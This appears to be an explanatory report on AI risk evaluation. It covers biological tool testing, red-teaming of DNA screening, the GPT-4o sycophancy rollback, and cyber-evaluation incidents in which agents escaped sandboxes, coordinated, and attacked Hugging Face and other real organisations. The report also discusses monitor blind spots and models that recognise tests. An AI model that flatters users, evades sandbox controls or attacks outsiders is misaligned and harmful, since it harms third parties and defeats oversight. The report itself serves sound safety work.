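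Smith and colleagues argue that the usual ways of choosing which chatbots to test do not work for biological tools. A few large companies build the leading chatbots, but many universities and companies build leading biological tools. The amount of computing used to train a tool is also a poor guide to whether it needs testing. A 2023 US executive order, since rescinded, required developers to report models trained mainly on biological sequences if the training took more than 10²³ calculations. AlphaFold 2 took about 3 × 10²¹, roughly a thirtieth of that.

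Smith and colleagues say that threat models are not clear enough for evaluators to choose which tools to test based on the harm they might enable. One tool might help design a more dangerous agent, while another might reduce the laboratory testing needed. Nobody knows which steps hold attackers back most, and the answer may depend on the attacker. Someone with few resources might gain most from a tool that makes a known pathogen cheaper to produce, while a well-funded group might gain most from one that helps design a new pathogen.

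They also warn that a test can create the danger it is meant to measure. A realistic test may require the tool to do part of the work of making a weapon. Whoever writes the test then has to work out how to do that part, and anyone who obtains the test can learn from it. They see little reason for a government to take that risk or pay for the test if it can get enough information from the literature.

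Where testing is justified, they want red-teaming to come first. If red-teamers find that a tool can provide harmful information, evaluators can turn that finding into an automated test for later models. A bad result on that test can prompt red-teamers to look for similar problems in other areas.

The main objection is that the literature lags behind the models. *ADAPT*, a proposal for detecting AI-enabled biological threats, gives an example. In April 2025 the US National Academy of Sciences stated that current AI tools could not design a self-replicating organism such as a virus from scratch. In September researchers published the first working genomes generated entirely by AI, for viruses that infect bacteria. These genomes were very similar to natural ones, and existing screening methods could detect them. The Academy may have been right at the time, but a government relying on its statement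 would have been out of date within five months.

Evo 2 is a better example of what the literature can miss, because the model did not change. In early 2025, its developers reported that it was poor at predicting the effects of mutations in human viruses. Later that year, Wei and colleagues found that a probe could get much better predictions from it. Smith and colleagues' scheme would allow a test when the literature is inadequate, but an assessor can't always tell that it is. A sensible addition would be to test any model whose low risk rating depends on a safeguard that nobody has tried to defeat.

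### What the risk indexes found

RAND and CLTR later carried out a large assessment of this kind, the 2025 Global Risk Index. Zakaria reports that they found 1,131 tools, most through a literature search and the rest through experts and targeted searches. They shortlisted 367 that might be among the most advanced, then chose 57 that covered a range of tasks, designs and abilities relevant to misuse. They scored each one on those abilities and on how mature and available it was.

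RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* rated 13 of 57 tools red, for high concern, and 15 amber, for case-by-case follow-up. The remaining 29 needed no immediate action. The researchers selected the 57 from the most advanced tools, so the results don't show what share of all biological tools is of high concern.

The index makes the testing problem much smaller, since specialists could plausibly write separate tests for 13 tools but not for 1,131. Zakaria calls for urgent, deeper assessment of the priority tools, including red-teaming, which follows the order of work that CLTR recommended. But more than 60 per cent of the red tools were open source, so tests of at least eight of the 13 would come too late to influence their release, and developers can't recall copies that people have already downloaded. Relying on published research generally has this weakness, because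 academics often release a model's code and weights along with the paper that describes it.

An index also goes out of date. Most of the 57 tools had appeared in the 18 months before the research, and NTI reviewed the field in spring 2026 and found steady, incremental progress since the previous winter. RAND describes existing assessments as mostly static and is developing an observatory that will keep tracking and assessing new tools. It will also offer a calculator that developers could use before publication to estimate a model's risk from its characteristics and their release plans. The result depends on what developers enter, and RAND says the calculator won't serve as a safety certificate.

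A separate RAND scoring tool from February 2026 assesses changes to five functions of viruses, such as which hosts they can infect, according to a summary by ThinkTankWeekly (2026). It rates how severe a change could be and how much technical ability someone would need to make it, including how far AI helps people with less skill. Separate ratings are useful because a modest danger that many people could produce calls for different precautions from an extreme one that only a few laboratories could produce.

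### A short list of capabilities

Pannu and colleagues want evaluators to agree on which abilities would be dangerous before they design tests. They start from categories of research that scientists and US officials already treat as risky, and give an example of an AI ability for each. When they wrote, only one of these abilities, designing virus variants that can evade immunity, had been fully achieved and scientifically validated.

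They prefer a list of abilities to a list of pathogens. A list of pathogens makes rules easy to follow, but it can miss a threat that nobody has named, especially now that biologists can transfer parts of one organism to another. A model that could make a virus more transmissible would be a concern whether or not that virus was on a list.

Evaluators can't test for every possible misuse, so Pannu and colleagues give priority to abilities that could lead to pandemics in people or animals, or to similar outbreaks in plants. Toxins can kill many people, but they do not spread from person to person. This priority may leave less testing for smaller but more likely attacks.

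Even with the list, chatbots and biological models would need separate tests. Pannu and colleagues expect chatbots to be tested with written questions and biological models with computational tasks. Some of these tasks already exist. For example, Evo 2's developers based part of their safety evaluation on ProteinGym, a benchmark scientists use to measure how well models predict the effects of mutations.

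Pannu and colleagues also want developers to decide in advance what score would be unacceptable and what they would do if a model reached it. BioRiskEval shows the need for such a threshold. It found that further training raised a correlation from 0.034 to 0.164, but there was no agreed level at which such a correlation becomes dangerous. A threshold would also make reassuring results more useful. If careful measurement showed that most biological models fell far short of the dangerous abilities, governments could leave those models alone.

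### A gap in the screening of DNA orders

Red-teaming has worked well on a safeguard outside the models, the software that many DNA suppliers use to check orders for hazardous sequences. To turn a design into a physical protein, researchers usually order the DNA that encodes it from a supplier. A supplier that checks orders can refuse a hazardous one even if the design model refuses no requests.

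In late 2023, Microsoft researchers began a confidential project to test biosecurity screening software. *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, 2025) describes how they used openly available AI software to design variants of hazardous proteins, then checked on computers whether the screening tools would flag them. They designed more than 75,000 variants, according to WBHM's *AI designs for dangerous DNA can slip past biosecurity measures, study shows*, and the tools could not detect them reliably.

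According to *The Paraphrase Project*, a summary of the work, the researchers worked with four DNA synthesis companies to test and repair the screening software. *Red-teaming as an imperative for strengthening synthetic nucleic acid screening* reports that the repaired software flagged 97 per cent of the variants. Wittmann and colleagues write in their abstract that the improvement applied to the variants more likely to keep their original function. A small fraction still escaped detection.

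The project had unusually good conditions for red-teaming. The testers were working against a safeguard that either flagged an order or did not, so they did not need to judge whether a reply was harmful. The people who could repair the safeguard took part, and the team could run the same variants through the repaired version. The project did not measure how dangerous the design software was.

False alarms matter as well as detections, as in the auditing games. *Red-teaming as an imperative* cites a separate study of BLAST, a standard program for finding similar sequences, in which an average of 34 per cent of results wrongly indicated similarity to hazardous sequences. That figure doesn't apply to the repaired software, but it shows how much unnecessary checking a crude screen could create.

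The first study left unclear how serious the gap had been, because nobody had made the proteins and tested whether they worked. In *Experimental Evaluation of AI-Driven Protein Design Risks Using Safe Biological Proxies*, Ikonomova, Wittmann and colleagues (2025) tested this in a laboratory with harmless proteins. They found that a variant could lose its activity even when its predicted structure was almost right. They concluded that the design systems could not yet reliably rewrite a protein so that it both worked and escaped screening.

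The experiment also shows that such evidence goes out of date quickly. The first abstract referred to "current" design systems, but a revised abstract limits the conclusion to models in common use in early 2024, when the work began. Ikonomova and colleagues add that this kind of testing takes a lot of time, skill and money, so laboratories are unlikely to repeat it for every new model. *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues, 2026) reports a further computer-based test, in which repaired screening was effective against widely used design tools but could fail against much better ones.

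The researchers also had to decide how much to publish, since a full account of the gap could have helped someone exploit it. Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* explains that they followed the computer security practice of keeping a weakness secret until a fix is available. They published after the fix was widely used, and placed the sensitive data and code with IBBIS, a biosecurity non-profit. Researchers who want access have to state who they are and what they intend to do, and a committee of experts reviews each request.

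Wei and colleagues published their BioRiskEval results openly, arguing that the data and code they used were already public. This is reasonable but doesn't fully answer Smith and colleagues' concern, because scattered materials can become more useful once someone assembles them into a working test. Restricting access reduces that risk but slows independent checking. Pannu and colleagues suggest a secure system through which developers could share biosecurity tests with each other and with governments, which would let more people check the work without making the tests public.

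## What deployed systems and incidents reveal

The tests described so far take place in conditions that somebody chose. Once people use a system, its developer can also observe what it does in situations nobody planned, including the slow harms that exercises leave out by design. Evidence of this kind has four main sources:

| Source | Question it can answer | Who has the data |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring of use | How often does a known problem occur? | The developer |
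| User reports | What do people notice and object to? | The developer, and the public when users post complaints |
| Incident investigation | How did one failure happen, and what would have stopped it? | The developer and anyone harmed, with outsiders by invitation |
| Field test | What happens when the system meets a few real people or real systems? | Whoever runs the test |

Monitoring usually means using software to scan conversations or agents' actions for problems chosen in advance. OpenAI, for example, could check its forecasts of misbehaviour only because it also counted the same behaviour in real use. User reports can include other problems, but only if people notice them and care enough to complain.

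### An update that flattered its users

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it told people what they wanted to hear. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

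Before a release like this one, OpenAI ran four kinds of check:

- Fixed sets of test questions covered mathematics, coding, chat and personality. The results generally looked good.
- Safety tests dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users, along with answers on subjects such as suicide and health.
- Staff who specialise in model behaviour talked with the new version. Some of them said that it "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style.
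- In an A/B test, which gives different versions of a product to different users and compares the results, the small group with the new version seemed to like it.

None of these checks measured sycophancy. OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk for some time, and the company's Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, explicitly discourages sycophancy. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that it was concerning for the company to deploy a model whose goals differed so clearly from the ones the company wanted. OpenAI had researchers working on emotional reliance, but their work was not yet part of the release process.

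OpenAI reserves red-teaming for its most advanced models and for risky new products. It did not mention any red-teaming in its account of this update, which it had expected to be fairly subtle. A red team testing whether the model would help with crime would probably have missed the problem, because the users most at risk were sincere.

The company then had to decide whether good quantitative results outweighed a few testers' unease. It decided they did, and later called this "the wrong call".

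OpenAI's A/B test of the update had a comparison group, which most observation lacks, but it measured the wrong outcome. It tracked thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between replies, and patterns of use. The update had added a training signal based on thumbs ratings, which OpenAI believes helped make the model too agreeable. A model trained to win approval is likely to do well on a test of approval, so the result was weak evidence that the update was good for users.

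Real use revealed within three days a flaw that every formal check had missed. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT’s sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes widespread reports that ChatGPT was supporting delusions and destructive ideas. OpenAI watched early use for two days and concluded by Sunday 27 April that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. Neither of OpenAI's accounts gives the share of replies affected or the number of people harmed, so the episode is weak evidence of how common the failure was.

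The cause is also less certain than the failure. OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes, each beneficial-looking on its own, may have combined to cause the sycophancy. To confirm that, the company would have to train versions that each leave out one change and compare them.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measure whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. It was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model it never planned to release. Each agent was supposed to work alone in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer, without internet access. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards it uses in its public products so the results would show the models' full ability.

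METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), produced with a researcher from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes how agents looked for ways to cheat when they got stuck on some tasks that were unintentionally impossible. About 1,200 agents came to share an improvised message board, where they posted more than 70,000 messages and files. Between 11 and 13 July, about 700 of them took part in an attack that compromised parts of the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

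Investigators disagreed about why the agents attacked Hugging Face. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) reported that the agents were looking for the test's solutions. METR found that within hours they had worked out how to generate the answers, and that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring software worked, because they expected it to reject answers obtained by cheating. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) confirms that many agents continued for this reason, though it still lists the search for solutions as a primary reason. It adds that OpenAI's version of the software did not check for cheating, so the attack could not have improved the agents' scores.

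Hugging Face detected the attack first, stopped the activity on its own systems, and announced the breach on 16 July. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer concerned about its own data. An alert followed on OpenAI's systems on 19 July, and its staff connected it to the breach on 20 July.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) emphasizes that OpenAI had missed several earlier warnings. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and agents reaching the internet when they should not have. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run, but the on-call staff advised that the run could continue. On 5 July, the company discovered that agents had taken control of an internal software service. It made repairs and resumed the tests two days later. The leaders who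 handled that problem did not know about the message board or understand its significance. Monitoring had produced much of the necessary evidence, but nobody had combined it.

OpenAI says it had tested and validated the sandbox. That testing did not protect against unknown flaws in the software service, which the agents were allowed to use. OpenAI's monitors, which read models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, covered many training runs and most internal use of coding agents, but not the ExploitGym evaluations.

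OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. But OpenAI improved its monitoring using what it learned from this incident, so a fairer test would use an incident that the monitors' designers had not studied.

The 700 agents shared tools and influenced one another, so they count as roughly one campaign. The incident therefore can't show how often agents working separately would break into a real company.

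It also happened without the safeguards used in OpenAI's products. In a test built afterwards, adding ChatGPT's usual instructions and software reduced the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure, by a factor of more than 100 in the largest case.

### When the evaluation causes the harm

The victims of the Hugging Face attack had no part in the evaluation that caused it. Evaluations by two other organisations also led to attacks on outsiders, for different reasons:

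| Evaluation | Internet access | Who discovered the activity | Extent |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's ExploitGym runs | Blocked, but agents got around the controls | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | About 700 agents |
| Irregular's tests of Claude models | Left open by mistake | Anthropic, in a later review | 7 runs |
| UK AISI's hacking exercise | Open on purpose | UK AISI's security team | 10 of 122 runs |

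After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six runs, which Anthropic groups into three incidents, a model gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems. All six runs used tests built by Irregular, a company that evaluates models for leading developers. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a setup mistake had left the connection open.

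Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* explains that one test had a real victim because Irregular's engineers had invented a company name for the target without realising that it matched a real website. Models from OpenAI and Meta also compromised outside organisations during Irregular's tests, according to Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026).

Irregular says that incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. At that rate, someone who read 300 randomly chosen logs from start to finish would have at least a 97 per cent chance of finding no incidents. Automatic monitoring is difficult too, because the logs of a hacking test are full of attacks by design, and most existing tools flag attacks that are a legitimate part of the test.

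In September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, from January, in transcripts that its first search had overlooked. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts from many kinds of tests and training, and had Claude examine the 9.2 million that showed possible signs of internet access. The scan found no other incident of similar severity. It found the four known incidents again, which is limited evidence that it can detect such incidents.

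Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July it had called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a model failure, partly because the models had described their surroundings as a simulation in their written reasoning. It had also said it was cautiously optimistic because the newest of the three models stopped once it recognised that its target was real.

Researchers checked these conclusions by restarting the models from points in the transcripts and changing the evidence they saw. Claude Mythos 5 continued its attack when researchers gave it clearer evidence that the internet was real, and stopped only when that evidence was unambiguous. The newest model continued in most of its reruns, so its original decision to stop may have been luck. Anthropic now says the models showed biased reasoning and recklessness, although it still believes proper isolation would have prevented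 the incidents. Its pre-release audits had not revealed misalignment this severe.

UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. The institute deliberately allowed internet access so that agents could download tools. In ten of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions directed at real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project, but a human maintainer rejected it. The institute has found no evidence that the actions caused harm. Its security team noticed unusual traffic on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and ended all the runs within an hour.

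The rate of about 8 per cent (10 of 122 runs) is a poor estimate of how often agents misbehave, because most of the actions came from one agent's sustained effort and later agents reused accounts it had left behind. Some runs also had faulty instructions, which led the agent to conclude that it could not solve the task within the permitted limits.

The features that make these tests informative also make them dangerous. Evaluators switch off safeguards to see a model's full ability, set very hard tasks to find its limits, and add realistic details so the results apply outside the test. A mistake in the setup might only spoil a weak model's score, but it can lead a capable agent to attack someone who never agreed to take part.

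The three cases need different fixes. OpenAI needed stronger isolation and a faster response to warnings, while Irregular needed to check its connections and the names of its targets. UK AISI had to reconsider a risk it had accepted when models were weaker. It now plans to justify each decision to allow internet access, and to add monitoring that can block an agent's actions during a run. However, evaluators can't disconnect every test from the internet. Irregular argues that some threat scenarios are less realistic without it, since real attackers use it.

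### What observation misses

Observing a deployed system provides evidence only after people have been exposed to it. That may be tolerable when the harm is a flattering reply and the developer can withdraw the update within days, but not when the question is whether a model could help someone start an epidemic.

Many harms also go unreported. When Anthropic tried to contact the three organisations that its models had attacked, it reached two, and neither had noticed the attack. People who enjoy flattery have little reason to complain about it, even if it leads them to a bad decision. Nobody knows what share of harms gets reported, so a lack of reports doesn't show that a system is harmless.

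Automated monitoring can fill part of this gap, but it can miss incidents too. When Anthropic tried several monitors on its incidents, its new live monitors reliably caught the behaviour. Another set of monitors, which read a model's reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because they too treated the model's claims to be in a simulation as true.

Most observation has no comparison group. If someone quits a job after a chatbot praises the idea, the transcript can't show what that person would have done without the chatbot. When studying the model's behavior, researchers can partly solve this problem by rerunning the model with one detail changed, as Anthropic did, but they can't test the person's decision this way.

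Evaluators can also recreate an incident and test other models on it. In Anthropic's reconstruction of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, compared with roughly 30 per cent for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models took such actions only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated. This awareness makes it hard to infer from the lower figure how often they would act harmfully in the real world.

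Outsiders usually see only the records that a developer gives them. METR's three investigators worked at OpenAI for six days and received about 1,300 transcripts. OpenAI set the dates they could examine and could remove any non-public information from their report. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a summary by one of the three, lists the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards among the questions outside their scope.

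METR says that OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions except where the report notes it. But METR also acknowledges that its wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators affected its decisions about drafting and redaction. The transcripts were so long that the investigators had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. Their findings about the behaviour of the agents under investigation are still more independent than OpenAI's own account, but they can't confirm that OpenAI's repairs will work.

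### Staged release, incident reports and outside access

A developer can limit how many people encounter a model's flaws by releasing it in stages. After withdrawing the GPT-4o update, OpenAI said it would sometimes add an "alpha" phase, in which volunteers try a model and comment on it before release. It also promised to block a release over problems with deception or personality, even when A/B tests look good.

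A small trial can miss rare problems for the same reason that a small benchmark can. Volunteers may also differ from other users.

Incident reporting has to work within a company before it can inform outsiders. OpenAI now expects staff who receive its most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Such a rule might have stopped the ExploitGym run on 27 June, if the alert had counted as severe. OpenAI (2026) is also reviewing how it agrees with outside testers on internet access, monitoring and the conditions for stopping a test.

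METR wants developers to track incidents systematically and investigate the worst ones in depth, with independent researchers leading or reviewing the work. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 cases in which agents from major developers acted against users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results.

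Totals like this depend on how people count. Irregular traces the companies' disclosures to a single evaluation scenario, while Anthropic says that each of its first three incidents involved a different scenario. OECD's *AI Security Testing Failures Lead to Unauthorized System Access* (2026), an entry in a public incident monitor, covers models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta together. A shared definition would make counts comparable, but calculating rates would also require knowing how many runs or conversations had taken place.

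Some investigators are getting broader access. Anthropic's agreement with METR initially lasts eight weeks and covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. Anthropic's employees may share confidential information with the investigators. METR also wants outside experts to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data, which would let them test explanations for themselves. UK AISI plans a METR review of its own incident.

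These investigations concern accidents during testing. An outsider who wanted to know how many ChatGPT users received sycophantic replies in April 2025 would still depend on OpenAI, which holds the conversations. OpenAI has good reason not to share them, since people tell chatbots about their health, work and families. But a developer could publish exact counts of failures without revealing anyone's conversation.

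## Risk assessment, expert judgement and the combined safety case

For the worst harms, evidence from real use comes too late, and each test before release covers only part of the risk. Assessors therefore also start from the harm and work out what would have to happen for it to occur, using hazard analysis, risk models and structured expert elicitation. A safety case combines this analysis with the test results.

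### Hazard analysis

Hazard analysis comes from industries such as aviation and chemicals, where people try to anticipate accidents before they happen. Analysts name a loss they want to prevent, list the conditions that could cause it, and ask how each safeguard might fail. They can work backwards from the loss, using a fault tree, or forwards from the ways each part of the system could fail, using failure modes and effects analysis.

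For the legal chatbot, the loss might be that a tenant misses a court hearing and loses their home. For that to happen, the chatbot has to give a bad reply, and the tenant has to believe it, have no better source, and overlook the court's letter. A red team would examine the reply, while hazard analysts would look at the whole sequence and might find that the easiest fix is to print the court's telephone number under every answer about hearings.

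The method also covers people and procedures, such as the on-call staff at OpenAI who let the ExploitGym run continue after an alert. Analysts who had asked how an alert might fail to stop an attack could have listed the possibility that the staff who receive it lack the information to see why it matters. Attacking a model with prompts would not reveal that fault.

Hazard analysis lists possible failures but not their rates, and it includes only failures that somebody thought of. Few people would have listed an agent attacking another company to learn how a test's scoring software works.

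### Risk models

A risk model divides the path to a harm into steps and gives each a probability. Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024), in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, trace such a path for biological attacks from a harmful intention through design and laboratory work to release. They want evaluators to analyse the whole chain, because access to information is typically only an early step. When they wrote, they knew of no experiment connecting chatbot information with the later steps, and they concluded that the models of the time posed no immediate risk.

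That conclusion is now out of date. Several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because, as Bengio and colleagues report, tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices. Wet-lab trials have since measured some of the later steps. But the argument for looking at the whole chain still holds, and simple arithmetic shows why:

expected successes per year = N × p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄

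N is the number of people who try in a year, and each p is the chance of completing a step for someone who has completed the earlier ones. The figures in the following example are invented. A red team finds a jailbreak that makes a model write a workable plan for either of two crimes. Crime A requires a laboratory, crime B requires only a computer, and 100 people a year attempt each.

| Step (invented figures) | A before | A after | B before | B after |
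|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gets a workable plan | 80% | 90% | 2% | 60% |
| Obtains what the plan needs | 5% | 5% | 50% | 50% |
| Does the practical work | 2% | 2% | 40% | 40% |
| Avoids being stopped | 10% | 10% | 40% | 40% |
| Expected successes per year | 0.008 | 0.009 | 0.16 | 4.8 |

The red team's report could be equally alarming in both cases. The jailbreak raises the total risk of crime A by an eighth, because most people who try can already find a plan elsewhere. It raises the risk of crime B thirtyfold, because getting a plan was the main obstacle.

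The small effect on crime A depends on the assumption that the jailbreak helps only with the plan. If the model also coached people through the practical work and raised their chance of success at that stage from 2 to 10 per cent, the total would be 0.045 a year, more than five times the original figure. Only a trial with people could show whether this would happen. Easier access might also lead more people to try, which would raise N.

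Totals from such a model are much less reliable than comparisons. Suppose assessors know each of the four probabilities only to within a factor of three. If the errors are independent, the product is uncertain by a factor of about 3^√4, or 9, either way. If one mistake, such as a wrong view of attackers' skill, pushes all four in the same direction, the factor is 3⁴, or 81. The effect of the jailbreak on crime A is less uncertain, because dividing the risk after the jailbreak by the risk before it cancels out the three unchanged steps.

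### Expert elicitation

Assessors have no measurements for many steps, so they ask experts. In a structured elicitation, the organisers define the event precisely and give everyone the same background evidence. Each expert makes a private estimate, usually with a range, then reads the others' reasons with the names removed, and revises. Private first estimates keep the most senior person from setting everyone else's answer. The organisers then combine the results, for example by taking the median or by giving more weight to experts who did well on questions with known answers.

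For *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025), the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 experienced general forecasters to estimate the annual chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median expert estimate was 0.3 per cent, rising to 1.5 per cent if language models could match a team of top virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. With safeguards on the models and compulsory screening of DNA orders, the estimate fell to 0.4 per cent. Over ten years, annual risks of 0.3 and 1.5 per cent amount to about 3 and 14 per cent.

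The fivefold increase is a judgement that nobody can check soon, because even at the higher rate the expected wait for such an epidemic is 67 years. The median also doesn't show how far the experts disagreed. Their forecast of AI progress could be checked sooner. Most of the experts expected models to reach the virologists' level only after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had reached it by the time the results appeared.

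The forecasters who predicted the results of the 2025 wet-lab trial made the opposite error and expected novices to succeed more often than they did. Together, the two surveys suggest that experts underestimated how fast models would improve on tests and overestimated how much that improvement would help a beginner in the lab. An assessor who needs both estimates for a risk model can't assume that the errors cancel.

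### Claim, argument and evidence

A safety case starts with a claim, such as "this chatbot will not cause tenants to miss court hearings". The evidence might be that the chatbot answered all 500 test questions about hearings by referring the user to a solicitor. The argument explains why the evidence supports the claim, in this case because tenants will follow the referral. Writing out the argument makes it clear that the developer has not tested whether tenants do this, so the case needs either more evidence or a narrower claim.

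Large cases divide the main claim into smaller ones. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, does this for misalignment, meaning a model's pursuit of aims its developer did not intend. Its case has eight numbered claims. One is that severe misalignment which affects a model's behaviour everywhere, and which nobody has noticed, is "very unlikely". Four lines of reasoning support it:

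- Experience with earlier models makes it unlikely.
- Experience with training processes that researchers deliberately designed to produce misalignment makes it somewhat unlikely.
- The particular training of the models in question makes it somewhat unlikely.
- Anthropic's tests of the models' alignment make it unlikely.

Each of the four is weaker than the claim they support, so the case depends on their combined strength. The wording makes that strength hard to check, because readers interpret "somewhat unlikely" differently and cannot multiply it as they could a numerical probability. Another of the eight claims is that the threat modelling is sufficient. All the others depend on this claim, because a case can be correct about every path it covers and still omit the one that leads to harm.

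### How Anthropic judged Claude Opus 5.5

In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released on 22 September, Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons risk. CB-1 concerns helping people, mainly those with basic technical training, to produce known weapons. CB-2 concerns novel weapons, and a model would reach it if it could replace the rare specialists that a well-funded team would otherwise need. Anthropic treats Opus 5.5 as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2.

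These decisions require different standards of proof. A company can treat a model as having an ability without proving it, as a precaution. If it is wrong about CB-1, it has annoyed some biologists with unnecessary safeguards. The decision on CB-2 is a claim that an ability is absent, and Anthropic supported it mostly by comparing Opus 5.5 with Claude Mythos 5.1, which it had already judged to be below the threshold:

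| Evidence | What it supported | Where judgement filled the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Automated tests and red-teaming of Mythos 5.1 | Mythos 5.1 could not replace scarce experts | How good its ideas and advice were, in the opinion of a small number of specialists |
| The same range of evaluations on Opus 5.5 | It differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 | Whether a modest difference could matter |
| Weaknesses that Opus 5.5 shared with Mythos 5.1 | It also could not replace scarce experts | Which weaknesses are disqualifying |
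| Long test conversations about biological weapons | It responded better than Claude Opus 5 | How far this applies to real attackers |

The last row is evidence about safeguards rather than ability. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 with the expanded biological safeguards it had already applied to Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1.

The argument about weaknesses is stronger than a clean red-team result, because evaluators watched the model fail at work that a novel weapon would require. In a risk model, one very unlikely step keeps the overall probability low, however likely the other steps are. But the people in this threat model have money and staff. If their team already includes someone with good judgement, poor judgement in the model may not hold them back much.

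thezvi, in *Claude Opus 5*, raised a related doubt about Anthropic's July assessment of that model. Anthropic attributed the model's weaker showing in biology to unproductive checking of its own work and a poor sense of how large a task was. thezvi was not convinced, and noted that Opus 5 looked marginally better than Claude Mythos 5 on virology. A determined team might correct both habits with better instructions, in which case they are a problem of elicitation and not a limit on the model's ability.

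A judgement based on comparison with an earlier model also can't be firmer than the judgement about that earlier model. In June, Anthropic said its decision that Mythos 5 had not reached CB-2 was much less clear than earlier ones, and that it held the same view of Mythos 5.1 with some uncertainty. That uncertainty carries over to Opus 5.5. Anthropic reached the same pair of decisions for Opus 5 in July. Small steps can also add up if a developer keeps comparing each model with the last. Five releases, each 5 per cent more capable than the one before, make a total gain of 28 per cent, so assessors sometimes need to measure against the threshold itself.

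### Evidence that fails together

Several kinds of evidence are better than one only if they can fail separately. Suppose that three tests each miss 20 per cent of dangerous models. If the misses are independent, only 0.8 per cent of dangerous models pass all three. But suppose instead that 5 per cent of dangerous models recognise every test and behave well throughout, and that the remaining misses are independent. Each test still misses 20 per cent, but about 5.4 per cent of dangerous models pass all three. Adding more tests of the same kind can't bring the figure below 5 per cent.

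Kaur's general reason is that if a model adopts a single policy for how to behave when it suspects a test, every test measures that policy and not the model's underlying state. However many tests there are, together they can then provide no more information about that state than the policy does. The misalignment case is vulnerable to the same problem. Anthropic lists among the case's limitations the possibilities that evaluation awareness is more common, and models' covert abilities stronger, than the company believes. Either could weaken several of the case's claims at once.

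If the same few biologists write the tests, rate the answers and advise on the threshold, a mistaken belief about what attackers find difficult will affect all three. A safety case should therefore state what would make each piece of evidence wrong, so that readers can see which pieces could fail for the same reason. Evidence from a different kind of source, such as a wet-lab trial or records of real misuse, helps more than another test of the model's replies.

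Measurements can also be faulty in ways unrelated to the model. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) compares systems' safety with and without attacks and calls the difference the Resilience Gap. For some models the gap was unexpectedly close to zero or negative. Taken literally, a negative gap would mean that attacking the model made it safer. The benchmark's developers want both a safety claim and the measurements behind it to be reproducible and open to disproof.

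### Claims broader than their tests

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) states that external evaluators, including METR and a company called Frontier Design, tested the model before release. The work METR (2026) describes was too narrow to support everything in the system card. METR had access to the model for ten working days and used five tasks to study whether Opus 5.5 would greatly speed up AI research at Anthropic. It did not try to verify compliance with any of Anthropic's thresholds or to assess the model's alignment, and its work did not cover biology.

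METR also discloses that Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved the final text. METR worked without payment, but it depends on developers for access.

For chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic set the thresholds, ran or commissioned the tests and interpreted the results. It also revised its threshold for novel weapons between two risk reports. The change may have been justified, but a company that can change its own thresholds needs to explain the changes to someone who could object. The August report includes Claude's review of the misalignment assessment, which is hardly independent because the report is about Claude.

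Self-assessment has advantages, because developers know their models best and some of the evidence is too dangerous to pass around. Self-interest also does not always produce a lenient answer. Anthropic treats a model as having CB-1 abilities even though doing so costs it money and irritates customers. Self-assessment is weakest when a developer decides that a model has not reached a higher threshold, because an uncertain judgement then favours the same conclusion as the developer's commercial interest. A developer could reduce the problem by writing down before the tests which weaknesses would count as disqualifying, and by letting outside biologists see the unpublished results and publish their disagreements.

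### What laws require

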